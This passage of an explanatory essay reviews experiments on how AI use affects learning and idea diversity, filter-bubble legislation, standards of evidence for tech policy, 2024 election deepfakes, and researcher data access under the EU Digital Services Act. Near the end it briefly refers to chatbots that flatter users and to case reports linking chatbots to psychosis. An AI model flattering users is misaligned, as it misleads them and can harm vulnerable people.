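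More than half of that gap disappeared when the researchers corrected a flaw in the design. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so those left in the group without AI were probably better at maths. A second experiment, with 585 people, based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. People who had used AI then scored 71%, against 77% for those who hadn't, a gap of 0.20 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36). They also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference was not significant, so the evidence for reduced persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

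*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library new to all of them, and half had help from GPT-4o. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the GPT-4o group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other group, or 0.74 SD. They had not finished the tasks significantly faster. With only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true loss could be small or very large.

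Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%. But those groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been keener to learn.

### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with a chatbot that had no safeguards. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI, mostly ordinary ChatGPT. That half scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards, and 5.1 points higher on a second test a week later. Scores varied less on the second test, so both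 gains equal 0.27 standard deviations. Students who had used AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the first gain.

The difference between the Turkish and American results may come from what the students had to learn. Maths exams reward practice at solving problems, which students miss when they copy answers. Students can learn how carbon capture works from a good explanation, and those in the American experiment most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students with AI also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

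Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average was a gain of 0.18 SD, but the estimates varied widely. Learners tended to do worse where AI could do the practice for them, and better where designers had made it act as a coach. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested one of the more successful designs, giving some of its 334 university students a tutor based on the course text. Contractor and Reyes put the tutor's effect on exam performance at 0.34 SD. The average combines tools that help with tools that harm, so a school can't rely on it when choosing a chatbot.

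*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between studies of older and newer models, or between shorter and longer studies.

Many claims that AI harms learning are not based on such measurements. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 224 papers on the harms of AI in computing education. Harms to cognition had the most empirical support, but the share based on evidence was only 28%, even counting surveys and interviews.

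AI could also affect students through their teachers. FutureEd reports that in a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkey, giving teachers AI reduced student engagement. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish studies, thinks the teachers were using it to produce materials with very little input of their own.

### With the tool, without it, and years later

The experiments look quite different depending on which outcome one reads.

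| Experiment | While using AI | Without AI, straight afterwards | Without AI, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, ordinary chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | 0.48 SD better | 0.19 SD worse | Not measured |
| School maths, tutoring version (Bastani and colleagues) | 1.26 SD better | No clear difference | Not measured |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu, Christian and colleagues) | Better | 0.20 SD worse | Not measured |
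| New programming library (Shen and Tamkin) | Not significantly faster | 0.74 SD worse | Not measured |
| Unfamiliar topic, ordinary ChatGPT (Contractor and Reyes) | Essays slightly better, not significant | 0.27 SD better | 0.27 SD better |

If people will always have a reliable tool, their performance with it matters most. Few people worry, for example, that they can no longer work out square roots by hand. For patients in Poland, the important comparison is between colonoscopies done before AI was introduced and those done with AI afterwards. The adenoma detection rates were 28.4% and 25.3%, so if the two groups of patients were comparable, the software did not clearly improve detection.

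Unaided skill matters when the tool fails or when someone has to catch its mistakes. The programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on the quiz questions about debugging, the skill they would need to check an AI's code. Unaided skill also matters when later learning depends on it, as algebra depends on fractions. For a routine task that the tool does well and nobody needs to check, a loss of 0.2 SD might not matter.

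There is least evidence on how AI use affects ability years later. Contractor and Reyes mention two other experiments with delayed tests, one after a day and one after a week, and both found gains of 0.41 SD. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barcaui in which undergraduates had lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework. None of these studies shows what happens to a child who uses a chatbot for homework throughout school. If the child never learned the basics, the harm could show hysteresis, meaning that it would persist after the chatbot was taken away.

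School records can't easily fill this gap. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, most of all among students who seemed to have had AI do the work. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against blaming AI whenever students do better on homework than in exams, because the two also differ in format, timing and stakes. A convincing study would randomly assign classes to different rules on AI for a year and test the students without AI at least a year later.

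### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The study that got the most press attention was much smaller than most of these experiments. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of its members could not quote from an essay they had just written. Headlines said ChatGPT was eroding critical thinking or rotting the brain, although the researchers had asked journalists not to use such language.

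People have less to do when software writes their essay, so weaker brain activity during the task is not surprising. It does not show that they think less well afterwards. The study came closest to testing this in a fourth session, in which only 18 people took part. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it.

With 18 people in each of the three main groups, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.93 SD or larger, according to the formula used earlier for Meta's experiments. That threshold is nearly five times the loss in the Turkish school. Recording the same people repeatedly may have made the study somewhat more sensitive. But when a small study finds a significant effect, it often overestimates the size, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample. Shen and Tamkin's pilot with 20 programmers may be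 an example. It put the loss from using AI at 1.7 SD, more than twice the figure from their main study.

Surveys have linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. The second fractions experiment was randomised, so it is better evidence that relying on AI can make people do worse on their own. However, the effect was small, and the researchers measured it only minutes after people lost access to the AI.

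### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

The last claim about AI, that people who ask the same few models for ideas will end up with similar ones, is nearly the reverse of the filter bubble claim. In the best-known experiment, published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could first get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike, so each writer could gain from AI while readers got less variety overall.

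To measure variety, researchers usually have software turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare two texts, *a* and *b*, by the angle between their lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. The average over all pairs of texts in a group measures how similar the texts are.

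Later studies have mostly agreed with Doshi and Hauser that people produce less varied work with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite 2025 experiments on writing and brainstorming, by Meincke and colleagues and by Moon and colleagues, that found this. They also cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents' writing became more alike after they got an AI assistant. But in Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, essays by students with AI were about as similar to each other as essays by students without it. The average similarity was 0.774 without AI and 0.001 higher with it. They suggest that an open-ended essay question allows many good answers, whereas people who ask AI for ideas tend to get the same popular suggestions.

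Another possible reason is that too few students let ChatGPT write for them. Only 31% of those who could use AI had it draft text. If two essays become more alike only when ChatGPT helped to draft both, the share of pairs affected is

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

A 0.01 rise in the similarity of those pairs would then raise the group's average by only 0.001, the increase Contractor and Reyes found. So their result is weak evidence about what happens when nearly everyone drafts with AI.

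Whether sameness is harmful depends on the task. Two customers with the same broken router should probably get the same advice. But a company brainstorming for one excellent idea may do better with a hundred varied suggestions, most of them poor, than with a hundred decent versions of the same idea.

The effect may also last only as long as people use AI. When Contractor and Reyes's students wrote without it a week later, their essays no longer showed traces of AI text, and most of the small differences in style had faded. If the same is true of ideas, the ideas of people who stop using AI would become as varied as before, but few people seem likely to stop.

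## Deciding what to do before the evidence is settled

Lawmakers began writing rules against filter bubbles before anyone had published a large experiment on whether feed ranking polarizes people. In 2019 the Republican US senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. The bill takes its name from Pariser's book, according to JD Supra's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content*. Governments now face similar choices about chatbots, often with even less evidence.

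### Laws against the filter bubble

Thune's bill would regulate "opaque" algorithms, which select content by drawing inferences from data about the user. Tech Policy Press' *Filter Bubble Transparency Act Proposed in House* explains that a platform could keep using one, but would have to tell users and let them switch easily to a version that doesn't make such inferences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could seek fines for knowing violations.

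The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but it did not become law. In August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved it as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (Thune, 2026, *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*). The House of Representatives had passed its own package in June by 267 votes to 117. That package leaves out a legal duty of care towards young users, which senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). So a proposal that began as an answer to political isolation is now part of a child safety bill, although most research on filter bubbles concerns adults' politics.

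The European Union acted sooner. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users a month. Article 38 (reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*) requires them to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data. The law firm Freshfields links these rules to concern about political polarization, among other risks. Another article requires platforms to make the choice of version easy to reach. Campaigners have filed complaints under both articles against Meta, according to the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), and against YouTube, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026).

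A feed without profiling could be chronological, but it could also be a list of the most popular videos in the country, which could be full of angry politics.

A newer American proposal relies on a tax instead of users' choices. MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) describes a bill from Democratic senator Chris Murphy that would tax large social platforms at rates of 10% to 50%, but only if they use personal data to promote content.

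### Does switching off personalisation help?

The experiments provide little evidence that offering an optional unpersonalised feed would reduce polarization. Meta's chronological feed did not reduce hostility between parties and contained more untrustworthy content, and switching off X's algorithm did not change people's political views.

The X experiment offers one argument for an unpersonalised feed. Switching the algorithm on moved some people to the right, so a new user who started with a chronological feed might avoid a change that switching to one later would not undo. But neither the American bill nor the EU's law makes the unpersonalised feed the default, and most people in the experiment had kept the default. Neither requires the redesigned feeds that slightly reduced hostility by promoting constructive posts or adding news.

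People may want the choice for other reasons, such as privacy. The choice also helps researchers. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's permission because X already had such a switch. The Digital Services Act requires a similar switch on every very large platform, so researchers could repeat the experiment on TikTok or YouTube in Europe. They could still compare only the versions that the company chose to build.

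### How much proof to ask for

Twelve years passed between Pariser's book and the results of Meta's experiments. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) argues that the way research on technology works makes such delays likely. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper, companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce good causal evidence in time. Governments then struggle to justify regulation, which leaves companies with even less reason to pay for the research.

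Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or people affected by a technology would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy. The panels would require less evidence if the company had obstructed research and kept its own safety tests secret. The lower standard applies to testing remedies, a much smaller step than banning a product.

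Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* proposes a public list of possible harms that would be "bad if true". Early reports of severe incidents would go into a registry, and each suspected harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. Researchers could use the list to decide what to study, and designers could start on solutions before anyone had confirmed the harm.

The filter bubble would have belonged on such a list in 2011. Political personalisation in Google Search could have moved down after the first audits in 2013, while social media feeds stayed near the top until someone tested them. Ranking the two separately would have been more useful than a single verdict on "the filter bubble". But the registry, like case reports about chatbots and psychosis, would not count people who used a product without harm. A news story about one case could also prompt a rush of similar reports,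 and readers could easily overlook the words "if true".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding more proof can also be a way to delay action. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that the existing evidence on AI is skewed because companies disclose selectively, they employ or fund many of the researchers, and their products' effects on society are hard to measure.

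Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they do it (process regulation). In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, since these produce the missing information. Their fifteen suggestions include independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place, while the United States and Britain each had one, a government institute for AI safety.

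Casper and colleagues also criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, which held that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They call the article's milestones too vague to act on, and object that it did not disclose that five of its writers had ties to companies. Readers should have known about those ties, but the two sides disagree less than these criticisms suggest. Both want incident reporting and monitoring, and process rules are not very committal.

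Some of the same seventeen researchers have since called more specifically for governments to encourage testing before release, track harms afterwards, make companies publish more about safety and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest agreeing in advance on which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on a plan. Suppose lawmakers had decided in 2015 to require chronological feeds if a large trial showed that they reduced affective polarization by at least 2 points out of 100. Meta's experiment would have counted against the requirement, and everyone would have known beforehand how to interpret the result.

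The comparison with tobacco has limits. In 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas the people who asked for more evidence about filter bubbles in 2016 turned out to be largely right about ranking. A request for proof sounds the same in both cases, so it is more informative to check whether the people asking for proof are helping to produce it. Matias says that some technology executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, and have also declined to fund the research needed to produce that evidence.

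### Technology panics

People have worried about new media many times before. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) recalls a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed about a technology and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they finish, a newer technology has the public's attention. She objects to research that arrives too late to be useful both in this article and in her later one calling for lower standards of evidence, although that call may seem to conflict with her warning about panics.

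Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, worry more about governments that act on weak evidence. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., although research suggested the law had no effect. Australia passed a ban on social media accounts for under-16s in 2024, possibly after misreading a study in which social media use and life satisfaction each predicted changes in the other. Mansfield and colleagues add that time and age limits can shift responsibility onto parents and away from companies with harmful content.

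They also think researchers are about to repeat a mistake with AI. Many studies of social media asked people to estimate their screen time. People do this badly, and screen time lumps together talking to friends, doing homework and watching videos about self-harm. A study of "hours of AI use" would similarly treat an hour of maths tutoring the same as an hour with an AI companion.

The history of panics is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular fear is justified. People call an alarm a panic only if it later looks exaggerated, so the list of past panics leaves out justified alarms, such as those about cigarettes and leaded petrol. If South Korea's ban on night-time gaming had no effect, that is evidence against the ban, not evidence that gaming all night is harmless.

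Expert reviews do not remove the disagreement either. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three American bodies' reports on social media and teenagers' mental health. Przybylski also worked on the paper by Mansfield and colleagues. Together the three reports cited 617 different academic articles, and their sources overlapped by less than 1%. The overlap could never have been large, because one report ran to 287 pages and another to 25, but less than 1% is still very little for reports on the same question.

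Two of the three gave nearly opposite advice in response to a similar gap in the evidence. The US Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media was safe for young people, and recommended limiting their access. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence that social media changed adolescents' health across the population, and cautioned against broad restrictions. Both findings can be true. Experiments can't settle the two bodies' disagreement, which is over whether companies should have to show that a product is safe or critics should have to show that it is harmful.

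### The deepfakes of 2024

A government that acts on a false alarm wastes money and may restrict something useful, while one that waits too long lets people come to harm. It is hard to tell in advance which mistake is more likely, as the fear of AI deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) shows.

In January 2024, at the start of a year with elections in dozens of countries, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, an automated phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. Many people expected a wave of similar attempts to keep people from voting.

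AI deception in the 2024 elections was less widespread than feared. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, taken from a collection by the magazine WIRED. Half were not intended to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, for example by editing a real video or hiring an impersonator. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

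WIRED's collection contains only what journalists noticed, and Meta's figure leaves out private messages and anything the fact-checkers missed. Neither source measured any effect on votes. Precautions may also have kept the numbers down. In February 2024, for instance, American regulators ruled that existing limits on automated calls also covered AI-generated voices. But if simple fakes made without AI work just as well, precautions against AI probably weren't the main reason the numbers were low.

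The alarm about deepfakes also did harm, because people who expect them can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

Research on the 2026 midterms found that ordinary chatbots sometimes gave voters wrong or outdated answers about how to vote, without anyone intending to deceive them. Those studies did not count deepfakes, so they can't show whether the original fear of deepfakes was more justified in 2026, when the tools were much better. They do show that preparing for one vivid threat can miss others, since labels on AI videos would not help a voter whose chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline.

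### When weak evidence is enough

The amount of evidence a government needs depends on the remedy it is considering. Suppose it suspects that a feature of a chatbot harms people, and a safeguard would prevent half of that harm. The safeguard is worthwhile if

probability that the harm is real × share of harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the safeguard

If the harm would cost society £100 million a year, and the government thinks it 20% likely to be real, the expected benefit is

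0.2 × 0.5 × £100 million = £10 million a year

A warning that costs £4 million a year passes this test, but an age check fails if it costs £30 million a year and prevents no more harm than the warning.

Those figures assume that people recover as soon as the company removes the feature. If a year of exposure instead harms people for five years, it does £500 million of damage. The expected benefit rises to £50 million, and the age check passes too. Dividing each safeguard's cost by the harm it would prevent gives the lowest probability at which it is worthwhile:

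| | Warning (£4 million a year) | Age check (£30 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm ends when the feature does | 8% | 60% |
| Harm lasts five years | 1.6% | 12% |

So the same evidence can justify one safeguard and not another. It also matters whether the government can undo the safeguard. Suppose a trial would settle the question in two years and the harm is the kind that ends with the feature. Introducing the warning now gains 2 × (10 − 4) = £12 million on average compared with waiting for the trial. But if the government could not repeal the warning for ten years, there is an 80% chance that companies would pay for another eight years after the trial had shown it to be useless:

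0.8 × 8 × £4 million = £25.6 million

Waiting would then be better, but acting at once would be better if the law expired after two years unless the trial found harm. This only works if someone runs the trial, which took more than a decade for filter bubbles.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for chatbots, and people reasonably object to putting a price on a suicide. The calculation still helps identify which disagreements matter. Suicide is irreversible and showing a crisis helpline takes little effort, so case reports are probably enough to justify that safeguard. A ban on companion chatbots for adults would take away something that seems to relieve some people's loneliness, so it needs much better evidence.

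By the same reasoning, the EU had a fair case in 2022 for requiring platforms to offer a feed without profiling, because the requirement was fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Later experiments suggest that it prevents almost no polarization, so the case for it now has to rest on privacy, choice and its value to researchers.

### Who can get the data

The academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020 needed Meta's agreement. The Digital Services Act gives researchers in Europe a legal route to platform data. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that they can ask a very large platform directly for public data, such as public posts. For internal data they must apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data secure and will publish their results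 free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or what companies do about them.

The second route has been slow. Regulators began assessing applications on 29 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that they had received 49 by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. The older duty to share public data has had more effect, and the Commission says it has fined X as part of enforcing it.

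The DSA now partly covers chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine had first proposed this three years earlier (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, including with the rules on data access, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

The new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, so a researcher could plausibly request data on whether Green and conservative voters get different answers about an election. It is less clear whether the law covers a lonely person's conversations with ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's risk assessments must consider users' mental well-being. Because the law gives researchers a right only to data, they might be able to request the results of tests OpenAI has already run, but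 they can't make it run a new experiment, such as assigning some users to a less flattering chatbot.

Elsewhere, outsiders mostly depend on what AI companies choose to publish, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of troubling conversations. They can also query the chatbots directly, but many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests whether those safeguards work may risk losing access or facing legal action.

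American regulators can demand internal documents that no academic could obtain. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. But the FTC is looking for violations of the law and does not have to publish what it collects, so even after a thorough investigation, the public might not learn how often chatbots harm people.
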